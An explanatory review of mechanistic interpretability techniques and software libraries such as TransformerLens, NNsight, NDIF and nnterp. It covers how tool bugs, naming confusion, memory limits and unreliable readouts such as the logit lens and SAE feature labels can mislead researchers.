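# The limits of mechanistic interpretability tools, and what user research has found

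## How researchers reverse-engineer a network, and the tools they use

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs, by reverse-engineering its internal parts. Developers design the training process but don't write those parts by hand. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers almost never understand the inner workings of the resulting network. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) compares the task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

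Older explanation methods, such as saliency maps, mark the parts of an input that most influenced an output. Mechanistic interpretability studies the computation between input and output, which requires software that can record and change a network's intermediate results. Sawant and Krejčí (2026) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* that ordinary machine-learning software is better suited to training networks than to dissecting finished ones. Researchers have therefore built specialised tools.

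### Inside a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) uses two prompts to introduce newcomers to the field through a browser tool of the same name. A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in the city of" with "Rome".

The model first splits a prompt into tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a fragment of one. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters anyone can download), splits "Colosseum" into four tokens. The model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then refines that vector through a stack of layers. The vector it computes at a given layer and token position is called an activation.

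Each layer has two kinds of working parts. Attention heads move information between token positions. A head working at "city" can read from "city" itself and from earlier positions, but never from later ones. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, works on one position at a time and transforms what it finds there. Both add their results to a running state instead of overwriting it, and Rai and colleagues write the update for one token position as

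hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the state after layer l, aₗ is the contribution of the attention heads in that layer and fₗ is the contribution of the MLP. This running state is the residual stream. Because it is a sum, a researcher can separate the contributions and examine what a single head or MLP put in.

After the last layer, the unembedding step multiplies the state by a matrix to give every token in the model's vocabulary a score, called a logit, and a further step converts the logits into probabilities. The model makes this prediction at every position in the prompt, but only the one at the final position supplies the next token. To produce a second token, the software appends the first to the prompt and runs the model again.

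### Four methods

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, divide the field's methods into those that observe a network without altering it and those that intervene. The logit lens belongs with the observers. It applies the model's final output step to an activation from an earlier layer, and so shows which tokens that activation comes closest to:

logit lens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) × W

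Here LayerNorm is a rescaling that the model also performs before its real output, and W is the unembedding matrix. In the Eiffel prompt, the logit lens at layer 20 above the word "Tower" ranks "France" first and "Paris" third. This shows that some information about the tower's location is present well before the model answers, but not whether later layers use it. Sharkey and colleagues explain that the logit lens captures only an activation's direct effect on the output and misses its indirect effect through the layers in between.

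Activation patching is an intervention that replaces an activation in one run with the one from another run, to see whether the output changes. The experiment takes three runs. The first saves the activations on the Eiffel prompt, the second confirms that the model answers "Rome" on the Colosseum prompt, and the third repeats the Colosseum prompt with one activation overwritten. Lincroft and colleagues take the layer-20 activation at "Tower" and use it to replace the same layer's activation at "um", the last token of "Colosseum". Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct then answers "Paris".

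Researchers use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) because single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions. An SAE is a small network that researchers train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. A feature here is a direction in activation space that researchers take to stand for one concept, such as Paris or landmarks. Training yields only the direction, so researchers assign the concept afterwards, usually by reading the texts on which the feature is most active and looking for what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often call what an SAE finds a "latent" instead, because "feature" can refer to several different ideas.

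A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that researchers think produces a particular behaviour. Rai and colleagues give the example of an induction circuit, which continues a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Suppose a text contains "Mr Dursley", split into the tokens "Mr", "D", "urs" and "ley", and later reaches "Mr D" again. One attention head has stored, at the position of "urs", the information that the previous token was "D". A second head, in a later layer, uses that information to find "urs" and raise its score as the next token. Researchers test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it and measuring its faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's behaviour the circuit still reproduces. The attribution graph is a newer, related tool that shows how features influence one another and the output for one prompt.

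### What one patch establishes

The change from "Rome" to "Paris" is stronger evidence than a logit-lens reading because it shows that the model's answer depended on the information in the activation. The inserted activation was enough to produce the other answer in that prompt, at that layer and position. Lincroft and colleagues caution that the patch does not establish that the information is only at that site, or that the same site would matter for another pair of landmarks. Researchers normally test many layers, positions and prompt pairs before generalizing.

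Sweeping over positions does not show whether the patched layer computed a result or received it from an earlier one. An activation at layer 20, for example, already contains the results of the layers before it. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, stress that patching a late component can restore a behaviour even when an earlier component did the important computation, since the patch carries the earlier result with it. The Eiffel activation may therefore come from the place where the model looked up the tower's location, or from a later point that only passes the answer on.

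The choice of prompts also determines what the experiment can find. Both prompts are in English, name a landmark and ask for a city, so any part of the model that handles them alike will look irrelevant, even if the answer depends heavily on it. Heimersheim and Nanda give examples of what other pairs would find. Patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates where the model stores the language of the text. Using prompts that differ only in "city" and "country" locates the parts that determine which fact about the landmark to retrieve.

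The direction of patching also determines what it tests. A researcher can copy activations from a clean run, where the model shows the behaviour, into a corrupted run, where it does not, to test which activations are sufficient to restore the behaviour. Copying in the other direction tests which activations are necessary to maintain it. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the difference with a component C that takes input from A and B. If C needs both inputs, restoring A alone does not restore the behaviour, because B is still corrupted, but corrupting A alone breaks it. If either input is enough, restoring A alone restores the behaviour, and corrupting A alone has no visible effect. A researcher who patches in only one direction can therefore miss both A and B.

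Real transformers contain backup heads, which take over when a researcher disables the head that normally does the job. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the backup made up for about 70 per cent of the loss, which made an important head look much less important than it was. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023), which tested models of up to 6 billion parameters, found that researchers could also reach different interpretations depending on which metric they chose and how they corrupted the prompt.

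### The research cycle

A single patch is usually a small part of a longer investigation. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard description of such an investigation, a three-step workflow drawn from earlier circuit studies.

Researchers begin by choosing a behaviour, a dataset of prompts that elicit it, and a metric for how strongly the model shows it. In one study that Conmy and colleagues reviewed, the prompts were sentences such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15". GPT-2 Small, an early and much-studied language model, completes this one with a number above 17. The metric was the probability the model gives to numbers above 17 minus the probability it gives to 17 and below. For the landmark prompts, a natural metric would be the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome".

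In the second step, the researcher chooses the level of detail: whether to analyze whole attention heads and MLPs or single neurons, and whether to separate the token positions. In the third step, the researcher patches repeatedly to remove as many unnecessary components and connections as possible, leaving the candidate circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda advise starting coarse, with the residual stream, and moving to finer units once the rough location is clear.

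Conmy and colleagues automated the third step with an algorithm called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, removing each connection in turn and leaving it out if the model's predictions shift by less than a set threshold. On the number task it kept 68 of about 32,000 connections in GPT-2 Small, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. The algorithm does not explain what the remaining parts do. The three steps don't include that explanation, and in 2023 researchers had to work it out themselves.

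Sharkey and colleagues describe the work at a more general level, as a cycle of decomposition, description and validation. Researchers break the network into parts, which may be heads and MLPs or SAE features; they form hypotheses about what each part does; and they test the hypotheses. Taken together, the two accounts give the sequence that most projects follow in some form:

1. Choose a behaviour, a dataset and a metric.
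2. Choose the level of detail.
3. Run interventions to find the parts that matter.
4. Describe what those parts do.
5. Validate the description, and return to an earlier step if it fails.

Sharkey and colleagues list validation as one of the important things the field needs to improve. They write that researchers have commonly treated hypotheses as conclusions, partly because proper checks take a lot of time and labour. A good description of a component should let a researcher predict when it will be active, what will happen if it is disabled, and on which unusual inputs the model will fail. In some cases, the researcher should also be able to build a replacement for the component by hand. Heimersheim and Nanda similarly distinguish exploratory from confirmatory experiments. To explore, a researcher patches components one at a time on a narrow set of prompts. To confirm a hypothesis, the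 researcher uses a wide set of prompts that varies everything the hypothesis mentions, and corrupts all the components outside the circuit at once to see whether the behaviour persists.

### Four families of tools

Libraries for activation access serve the third step most directly, and much of the rest depends on them. They let a researcher attach hooks, which are pieces of code that read or change the activation passing through a chosen point in a model. TransformerLens and NNsight are the best-known examples. They cover many models; the release note for version 3.0 of TransformerLens (2026) lists 48 architectures and 9,000 models. In principle, a researcher can program every step of the cycle with such a library, but must still choose the task, prompts and checks.

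Feature dashboards help researchers describe features. A dashboard is a page that shows the texts on which a feature fires, its label and its effects. Neuronpedia, an open-source platform, publishes more than 64 million dashboards for the Gemma 3 family of open-weight models alone. They cover features from SAEs and from transcoders, a variant that researchers train to predict a layer's output. Users can also intervene on a model through steering, which means raising or lowering a feature's activation to see or control its effect on the output.

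Circuit-discovery packages automate the search for the parts of a network that matter, and some also measure faithfulness. In *CircuitKIT*, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) report that researchers publish discovery algorithms, tests and follow-up interventions in separate code repositories with incompatible formats, so anyone who wants to combine them has to write the connecting code. They add that many algorithms require a matched corrupted version of every prompt, which is readily available for a few well-known tasks but laborious to construct for a new one. Seth and colleagues have a stake in describing these problems, since they built their own package to solve them. It includes thirteen discovery algorithms, though seven of these have been validated only on GPT-2 and a single standard task. A separate group of packages produces attribution graphs. The AI company Anthropic released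 one as open source in May 2025, with a viewer on Neuronpedia, and acknowledged in its announcement, *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), that the graphs reveal the model's steps only in part.

Large open-weight models need more hardware than many research groups own, so hosted services supply the computing power. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) presents together with the NNsight library, runs such models on shared machines with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Researchers write an experiment in code, and the service runs it remotely. According to Lincroft and colleagues, whose own tool depends on NDIF, the available models range from GPT-2 to Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, which has 126 layers. Researchers can use a hosted service throughout the cycle, but its selection of models determines which ones they can study.

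The families of tools overlap and depend on one another. For example, CircuitKIT loads its models through TransformerLens, and Neuronpedia hosts both dashboards and attribution graphs. An error in an access library can therefore affect a circuit that a researcher found with a different tool.

### Three ways a tool can fail

A tool can be unhelpful to a researcher because it is hard to use, gives wrong information about the model, or answers a question the researcher does not have. These problems need different fixes, and different kinds of studies reveal them.

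Tools that are hard to use waste time and cause mistakes, even when the method is sound. The logit lens, for instance, works best on prompts with a single predictable next token, and Lincroft and colleagues note that a stray space at the end of a prompt can change which token the model produces. Watching people work, or asking them about it, reveals problems like these.

An interpretability tool can be pleasant to use and still be wrong about the model, with no sign of the error. It may produce a convincing feature label or a tidy circuit that doesn't match what the network does. Sharkey and colleagues remark that it is often hard to tell a faithful explanation from a merely plausible one. User satisfaction is therefore weak evidence that a tool is accurate, and researchers have to test its explanations against the model.

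A mismatch between the question a tool answers and the question a researcher has is easier to miss, because the tool may be both usable and correct. Sharkey and colleagues report that SAEs trained on general text tend to lack good features for the refusal of harmful requests, whereas SAEs trained on chat conversations have them. A researcher studying refusal who opens a dashboard for the general-text SAE will find many accurate pages about other things. To discover this kind of failure, one has to know what researchers were trying to find out.

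A user's mistake, a bug in the tool and a real negative result can look identical to the researcher. Suppose a researcher copies an activation from a prompt about the Eiffel Tower into a run on a prompt about the Colosseum, and the model still answers "Rome". The prompt may have ended in a stray space, or the library may have written the activation to the wrong position. Or everything may have worked and the model keeps the information somewhere else, in which case the unchanged answer is a result. An observer might notice the space, but only a test of the library would expose the misplaced activation.

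## What software tests show about access to activations

To check whether a library has put an activation in the right place, developers usually compare the library with Transformers, a collection of model code that the company Hugging Face maintains and most open-weight models run on. A library that only reads activations should leave the model's output unchanged, so if the same prompt gives a different output, the library has altered the model. Developers publish these comparisons in papers, documentation and issue trackers. Most of them tested their own software, which makes their reports of faults more convincing than their claims of advantages.

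Most of this model code uses PyTorch, a machine-learning framework with built-in support for hooks. TransformerLens' *The Hook System* describes two features the library adds: a fixed name for every hook point and automatic removal of hooks at the end of a run. A hook that isn't removed stays active in later runs. If a researcher used one to switch off an attention head, the next "unmodified" run would be measured with that head still off.

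### Rewriting the model

Until version 3, TransformerLens loaded a model by copying its weights into the library's own transformer code, which all supported architectures shared. The queries of layer 5 (the vectors that attention heads use to decide which positions to read from) were therefore named `blocks.5.attn.hook_q` in both GPT-2 and Llama. Neel Nanda, who created the library, wrote in *Transformer Lens* that he wanted as little delay as possible between having an idea for an experiment and seeing its result.

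The cost of this design is that somebody has to write every architecture a second time, and the copy can differ from the original. To add a model such as Gemma 2, from Google's family of open-weight models, a developer has to get at least these steps right:

1. Split the attention weights into heads. Many recent models have fewer key and value heads than query heads, and a wrong count assigns weights to the wrong head.
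2. Scale the token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. Gemma multiplies them by a constant, and leaving it out shifts every later activation.
3. Encode the token positions. Many models rotate the query and key vectors by an angle that depends on position. With the wrong rotation settings, the vectors match the original before the rotation, but the logits do not.
4. Normalise with the right constants. Llama's code stores one of them under a different name from most other models, so the library may fail to find it.
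5. Cap the scores. Gemma 2 compresses large attention scores and large logits.

The maintainers list all of these errors in TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence*, a guide for people who add architectures to the current version. Some of them are hard to notice from the model's text. Gemma 2 caps its logits with the formula

capped logit = c × tanh(logit / c)

where c is a constant. With c = 30, raw logits of 30 and 24 become 22.8 and 19.9, so the gap between them shrinks from 6 to 2.9. Without the cap the same token still comes first, and a model that always picks the top token writes the same text. But a researcher who uses the difference between two logits as a metric, as in the "Paris" and "Rome" experiment, gets a result about twice too large.

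Small discrepancies are harder to judge, because two correct programs can round numbers differently. In 32-bit precision, the maintainers typically see differences below 0.00005 between their logits and Hugging Face's, and they treat differences of 0.0001 or more as suspicious. To tell a bug from rounding, they advise rerunning both programs in 64-bit precision, which shrinks rounding error by about eight orders of magnitude but leaves a discrepancy caused by a bug the same size. A developer can then find the bug by comparing the two programs layer by layer until their results first diverge.

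Researchers often run large models in 16-bit precision to save memory. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the maintainers consider a difference of up to 0.01 normal, which is large enough to hide a bug that a 32-bit test would expose. In mixture-of-experts models, each layer sends a token to a few of several alternative MLPs, and a tiny rounding difference can change which ones it selects. The activations then diverge by much more than the original error. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* gives a standard deviation of about 0.002 for the absolute logit error in a half-precision test of one such model, Mixtral.

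TransformerLens also changed the weights deliberately, to make activations easier to interpret. Before each attention or MLP block, a model with LayerNorm rescales the residual stream to a normalised vector x̂, multiplies it by learned scales γ and adds learned offsets β. The next step multiplies the result by a weight matrix W and adds a bias b. TransformerLens combined the two steps:

W(γ ⊙ x̂ + β) + b = (W diag(γ)) x̂ + (Wβ + b)

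⊙ multiplies the vectors entry by entry, and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. Both sides give the same result, but the activation between the steps is now x̂ instead of γ ⊙ x̂ + β. The library also subtracted averages from the weights that write to the residual stream and from the unembedding matrix. These changes leave the model's probabilities the same apart from rounding, but some saved activations no longer match Hugging Face's. Someone who trains an SAE on one version and applies it to the other is giving it inputs unlike those it was trained on.

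### Wrapping the original code

NNsight avoids a second implementation by running the Hugging Face code itself. *NNsight and NDIF* illustrates this with Llama-3.1-8B and the prompt "The truth is the". The researcher opens a block of code called a tracing context and, inside it, writes instructions to set three neurons in one MLP to 10 and save the output. NNsight records these instructions as an intervention graph, a list of operations linked to the points in the model where they read or write values. When the block ends, NNsight runs the model and the recorded operations together, and the model answers "lie" instead of "truth". The intervention takes three lines of code, compared with six using ordinary PyTorch hooks.

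NNsight records operations first and runs them later, which makes mistakes harder to find. The researcher can't print an intermediate value halfway through the block of code, because the value doesn't exist yet. NNsight can check the sizes and data types of the recorded operations before running them. This catches many errors, but it doesn't catch an intervention that has the right size and is applied to the wrong neurons.

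Wrapping also keeps the names the original programmers chose. The list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama, so code for one fails visibly on the other. *nnterp* (Dumas, 2025) describes a change that caused a silent failure. From version 4.54 of Hugging Face's library, the layers of Llama and Qwen models returned their activations directly, whereas earlier versions had returned them inside a tuple, a container that can hold several items.

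Existing code used `[0]` to take the activations out of the tuple. If the code receives the activations directly, `[0]` selects the first prompt in the batch instead. Code meant to set the whole vector at the last token position to zero could then set only one number in the vector to zero, at every position of the first prompt. Python raises no error in either case. Dumas reports that the change caused silent bugs in many interpretability experiments, but gives no count.

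*pyvene* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) is a library that lets researchers specify an intervention in a short configuration instead of programming it. The configuration names the layer, the component and the type of intervention, and the researcher then supplies the prompts and token positions. Other groups can download the configuration with the model and run the same intervention. Wu and colleagues used the library to reproduce a well-known study of where GPT-2 XL stores facts, and the main experiment took about 20 lines of code.

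pyvene also works on recurrent networks, which run the same module again for every token. An ordinary hook would fire at each of these steps, so pyvene counts them and acts only at the chosen one. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that support for such complex interventions makes the library less efficient, and in 2024 they had yet to work out how to spread the work over several GPUs, the processors that run these models.

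A researcher can still choose the wrong position in a configuration. Python counts from zero, so position 3 holds the fourth token. The pyvene paper describes position 3 as the third token in a comment beside one example, but correctly calls it the fourth in the text about another. A reader who copies the first example to intervene on the third token will intervene on the fourth instead, and the program will run without an error.

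Researchers have little reason to choose a library for its speed. The NNsight developers timed four libraries on the same machine, using a batch of 32 prompts. Activation patching on Llama-3.1-8B took about a third of a second with each. On the smaller GPT-2 XL, TransformerLens took 0.2 seconds and the others took 0.07. TransformerLens also needed 21 seconds to load the Llama model, compared with 4.5 to 6 seconds for the others, probably because it converted the weights to its own format. The current version skips this processing by default, so the loading figure may be out of date. The developers recommend that researchers with their own hardware choose a library based on usability, features and compatibility.

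### What nnterp standardises and checks

Dumas wrote nnterp in 2025 to give NNsight users one set of names without a second implementation of each model. The library gives each model's modules common names, while keeping the original names available. For example, `model.layers_output[5]` refers to the output of the layer at index 5 in GPT-2, Llama and Gemma. If a layer returns a tuple, nnterp unpacks it.

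When a researcher loads a model, nnterp runs four kinds of test:

- whether each module's output has the expected shape
- whether attention probabilities, if the researcher has switched on access to them, sum to 1
- whether an intervention changes the model's output
- whether skipping layers preserves the order of cause and effect

Dumas says the tests caught the Hugging Face change on the day it appeared, but cautions that they are sanity checks and don't prove the library correct. For example, an attention block and an MLP both return vectors of the residual stream's width, so a test of shapes can't detect that the library has confused the two.

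Dumas gives the coverage as 16 architecture families, with more than 50 model variants, in one place and as 21 families in another, and lists 26 model classes that passed the tests. For four of these classes, including the one for OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models, access to attention probabilities was still unfinished in November 2025. This feature depends on variable names in Hugging Face's code and can break if Hugging Face renames one. It also requires a slower way of computing attention. At that time, nnterp had no standard names for query, key and value vectors or for the activations inside an MLP, so researchers who wanted those had to use NNsight and the original names.

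### What TransformerBridge changed

In April 2026, TransformerLens itself switched from rewriting models to wrapping Hugging Face's code. Jonah Larson, who had become its primary maintainer two months earlier, wrote in the TransformerLens 3.0 release note that adding new models had been the biggest difficulty with versions 1 and 2. Support had lagged behind the field, and any difference from the Hugging Face version could cause bugs. The new component, TransformerBridge, runs Hugging Face's code and adds uniform hooks to it, using an adapter for each architecture that describes how its modules correspond to the standard parts. At its release, the bridge covered about twice as many model families as version 2.0, which had covered about two dozen.

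The adapter still needs the right settings, so the maintainers' list of numerical errors also applies to the new version. The maintainers test adapters against the Hugging Face model and publish a status for each one. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* says that this verification is ongoing and that text quality is tested only in English. The main test suite does not cover Mamba models, which are not transformers, but TransformerLens has 81 separate tests for them.

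For existing projects, the largest change is that the bridge leaves the weights as they are. The TransformerLens migration guide tells users to switch on a compatibility mode if their analysis depends on the old processing. According to TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode*, researchers should leave the mode off if they want logits identical to Hugging Face's, but switch it on to split a logit into the contributions of individual heads and MLPs, because the maintainers consider the attributions from raw weights wrong. Someone who moves an old project to the bridge without switching it on may get different attributions from the same model and prompt. The mode changes the loaded weights, and the user can undo this only by reloading the model.

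The documentation itself can mislead researchers. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Model Structure* uses the name `blocks.{i}.attn.hook_out` for both the residual stream after attention (hₗ₋₁ + aₗ in the residual-stream equation) and the output of the attention block (aₗ alone). Both are vectors of the same width, but patching the second replaces only the attention block's output, while patching the first also replaces the accumulated output of all earlier layers.

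The pages are also inconsistent about old hook names. According to the migration guide, they keep working unchanged, but according to the compatibility page, they work only in compatibility mode. Even in that mode, some old names refer to different activations in different architectures. In OLMo 2 and BERT-style models, which normalise at a different point in the block, certain hooks read the residual stream after attention instead of at the usual location. DeepSeek's V2, V3 and R1 models lack some of the query, key and value hooks because they store keys and values in a compressed form that doesn't separate cleanly.

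Version 3.0 also dropped the options for spreading a model over several GPUs and for loading only its first few layers. Larson wrote that the right way to support several devices was still being worked out, and planned a solution within about three months. In the meantime, the loss mattered more to researchers with large models than to those working on GPT-2.

### How much memory activations take

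Llama-3.1-70B has about 70 billion weights. At 16 bits, or two bytes, per number, they occupy about 140 GB, more than a single 80 GB GPU can hold. Activations come on top of that. One residual-stream vector per layer takes

bytes per token = number of layers × width × 2

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and a width of 768, which gives 18,432 bytes, or about 18 KB. The 70B model has 80 layers and a width of 8,192, which gives 1,310,720 bytes, or about 1.3 MB.

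Attention patterns grow faster, with the square of the text's length, because each head's pattern records how strongly every position attends to every other. The 70B model has 80 layers with 64 heads each. For a text of 1,000 tokens, the patterns take 80 × 64 × 1,000 × 1,000 × 2 bytes, or about 10 GB. Doubling the length of the text raises this to about 41 GB.

| What the researcher stores, at 16 bits | GPT-2 Small | Llama-3.1-70B |
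|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, 1 token | 18 KB | 1.3 MB |
| Residual stream, 1,000 tokens | 18 MB | 1.3 GB |
| Residual stream, 1 million tokens | 18 GB | 1.3 TB |
| All attention patterns, one 1,000-token text | 0.3 GB | 10 GB |

A researcher can save every activation of GPT-2 Small on a short prompt and decide later which ones to look at. TransformerLens has a function that saves them all by default. On the 70B model, the researcher has to choose which activations to save in advance, and the function accepts a filter for this. The residual stream at one layer takes only 16 GB for a million tokens, but a researcher who later needs a different layer has to run the model again. According to TransformerLens' *Releases*, until version 2.4.1 the software also needed almost twice as much memory as necessary to load a model.

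### Running experiments on someone else's machine

NDIF, the hosted service that accompanies NNsight, keeps its models loaded between experiments. Because NNsight records an experiment as an intervention graph before running it, a researcher can add `remote=True` to the code to send the graph to NDIF. The server runs the graph inside the model and returns only the values the researcher asked to save.

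Computing results on the server can save a lot of download time. At about 60 MB per second, the connection speed in one of the developers' tests, the 10 GB of attention patterns would take almost three minutes to download, and the 1.3 TB of residual-stream vectors would take about six hours. If the researcher needs only the difference between two logits for each prompt, the server can compute it and send back a few numbers.

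The developers compared NDIF with running the same code on a research machine, using models of 125 million to 66 billion parameters. Loading time on the research machine rose almost in proportion to model size, whereas NDIF users had almost nothing to load. Communication added a roughly constant delay to each patching experiment, and NDIF was faster from about 3 billion parameters upwards. The developers also compared NDIF with Petals, a service that spreads a model over volunteers' computers. NDIF and Petals performed about equally on ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at patching because Petals has to send activations to the researcher's computer for editing and then back. Both services ran as private copies on a single-GPU machine, so these timings don't include waiting behind other people's jobs.

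Researchers using the public service share a limited number of GPUs and may have to queue. They also depend on its availability and its choice of models. Deferred code is already hard to debug, and here it runs on a machine they can't inspect. The NDIF code is open source, so a group with enough hardware can install its own copy, but it then has to do the engineering the service was meant to handle.

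NDIF also offers only open-weight models. Its developers call the lack of access to proprietary models such as GPT-4 and Claude a key limitation, and argue that companies could adopt the same design without revealing their weights. Anthropic's internal tool for remote experiments, Garcon, lets researchers run arbitrary code inside the model, so each user needs a separate copy. NDIF accepts only intervention graphs, which lets several users share one copy safely.

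The developers also examined which models interpretability researchers study, using 184 papers from a 2024 survey of the field. They recorded the largest open-weight model in each paper and its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing earns about 25 per cent. Of the papers published since February 2023, 60.6 per cent studied models that score below 40 per cent, and only a small group studied models that score 70 per cent or more. More capable open-weight models were available during this period, so the developers suggest that hardware and engineering may be part of the reason researchers studied weaker ones.

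The count doesn't test that explanation, and the researchers who made it had built a service to remove those obstacles. Researchers also have other reasons to choose small models. Nanda tells newcomers in the TransformerLens introduction that many important problems need only a small model and a free online notebook, and earlier studies have already mapped some of GPT-2 Small's circuits. Still, the gap is clear in the data, and it limited what the field could claim about capable models in 2024. The count is too old to show whether NDIF has narrowed the gap.

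### What the issue trackers record

Users have documented the kinds of errors that the developers describe. The release notes for TransformerLens 2.15.1 include a fix to the position rotation in Llama models, and the previous release included a separate compatibility fix for Llama 3.3 70B. Ecosyste.ms's index of the project's tracker lists a bug report, since closed, that attributing logits to components gave different values for Gemma 2. The maintainers called the Llama rotation fix minor, but a researcher who had studied how those models use token positions would have had to check whether the results still held.

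Running several prompts together can also change the results. In *Batch vs single prompt outputs differ when using ReplacementModel*, the GitHub user louislichen reports that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a transcoder gave different results for a batch of prompts than for the same prompts run one at a time. The user had worked around a similar problem in TransformerLens with a proposed fix for left padding, the filler tokens that software puts in front of shorter prompts to make them all the same length. That fix did not solve the problem with ReplacementModel. This is a single user's report, but any researcher can repeat the check by running a few prompts both ways.

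Older projects that use TransformerLens' original implementation are now more exposed to such errors. In *Contributing*, the maintainers warn that they have suspended the acceptance tests for that code because the tests interfered with one another, so changes to it are released "essentially untested at the acceptance level". Existing projects can still use it throughout version 3.

An issue tracker contains the faults that somebody noticed, understood well enough to describe, and reported. It overrepresents popular libraries and errors that stop a program. A silent error, or a confusing name that delays every new user by ten minutes, may never appear in it. The reports also don't record how long people took to find each problem. They show that wrong activations, incompatible names, memory limits and remote debugging are real problems, but not which of them takes researchers the most time.

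## What tests show about tools that read activations

Even when a library returns the right activation, the researcher has only a list of several hundred or several thousand numbers. The logit lens and feature dashboards turn such lists into words. To test whether the words are reliable, researchers have compared them with the model's output, checked them against new texts, and repeated the method to see whether the results matched.

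### What the logit lens leaves out

The limits of the logit lens are easier to see with its formula next to the one for the model's real output:

logit lens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗ) × W

real logits = LayerNorm(hₗ + rₗ) × W

Here rₗ is the sum of everything the attention heads and MLPs after layer l add to the residual stream, and the lens omits it. Suppose that, ignoring the normalisation, the lens gives "France" a logit of 5 and "Paris" a logit of 3 at layer 10, and that later layers add 1 to "France" and 6 to "Paris". The model then answers "Paris", which has a final logit of 9 against 6 for "France". *PatchLens* gives a general warning that later layers may overwrite the token that ranks highest at layer 10.

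The lens can also miss information that the model is using. W has one column for each token, so the lens shows only what raises the score of particular tokens. Attention heads and MLPs read the residual stream through their own weight matrices, so a later head could, for example, use a direction that marks the text as Italian even if no single token stands out in the lens. The usual display leaves out still more, because each cell in its grid of layers and positions shows only the top token and one number. "Paris", which ranked third at the word "Tower", would not appear.

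The logit lens also ranks some tokens too high or too low for reasons unrelated to the prompt. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) found that this systematic bias persisted in GPT-Neo-2.7B until the very end of the network. According to *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025), this is likely because intermediate layers store information in different directions from those the unembedding matrix uses.

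The tuned lens corrects for this by adding a learned translation for each layer:

tuned lens(hₗ) = LayerNorm(hₗAₗ + bₗ) × W

Developers train the matrix Aₗ and the offset bₗ so that the lens's probabilities match the model's final probabilities at the same position as closely as possible. *LLM Microscope* (2025) explains that this corrects the direction and size of the intermediate vectors. Developers must train a separate lens for each model. With one matrix per layer, the matrices contain a total of about 7 million numbers for GPT-2 Small and 5.4 billion for Llama-3.1-70B.

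The translation also changes what the reading means. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the tuned lens shows what the model is likely to predict, not what it is computing, and cites 2026 evidence that it skips intermediate steps more than the logit lens does. The landmark prompt shows how this could happen. At "Tower", the model's next-token prediction is probably a word such as "is", and training pushes the tuned lens towards that word. "France" and "Paris" don't help predict it, so the clue that the logit lens showed at layer 20 could disappear.

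A similar doubt applies to early layers. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* found that the top-ranked tokens there came mostly from the ten most frequent in the vocabulary. The paper interprets these as the model's statistical guesses, but the pattern may partly come from the lens. If the lens had little information to translate, ranking common tokens highly would also reduce its training error.

### What an SAE reconstructs

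SAEs don't depend on the model's vocabulary, because they learn their own dictionary of directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, give the standard equations, which with the error written out are

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

h = W_dec z + b_dec + ε

The vector z holds the strength of every feature, and the function σ sets most of them to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, so W_dec z adds up the active features in proportion to their strengths. The error ε is the part of the activation that the features fail to reproduce. Training minimises

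‖ε‖² + α × (a penalty on feature activity)

where α sets the balance between the two. A higher α gives fewer active features, which are easier to read, but usually a larger error. Some variants, such as TopK SAEs, instead fix the number of active features in advance.

Each page of a feature dashboard describes one entry of z. If the model stores something important in ε, no feature page describes it.

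### What the top examples don't show

If the top texts on a feature's dashboard are all about watermelons, a researcher or a language model will label the feature "watermelon". The list is evidence that a strong activation means the text concerns watermelons, but it doesn't show whether the feature fires every time a text mentions one.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured the probability that a feature fires on texts similar to its activating examples, which they call its sensitivity. They give the example of a feature for harmful requests. If the feature fires on all such requests, studying it may reveal how the model handles them in general, but if it fires on only some, a researcher may wrongly generalise from those to the rest.

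The test had four steps:

1. Collect 15 short texts on which the feature fires: 10 of the strongest and 5 sampled according to strength.
2. Show them to GPT-4.1-mini and ask for new texts of the same kind, without giving it the feature's label.
3. Run 10 of the new texts through the model and the SAE.
4. Take the share on which the feature fires.

Tian and colleagues used new texts to test features from an SAE with about a million features, trained on layer 12 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. Most of the features they tested did well. But of the 1,347 features whose automatic labels scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new texts, including 23 that fired on a fifth or fewer and eight that never fired. Three of those eight may have failed because their texts opened with the relevant words, which gave the model no context before them.

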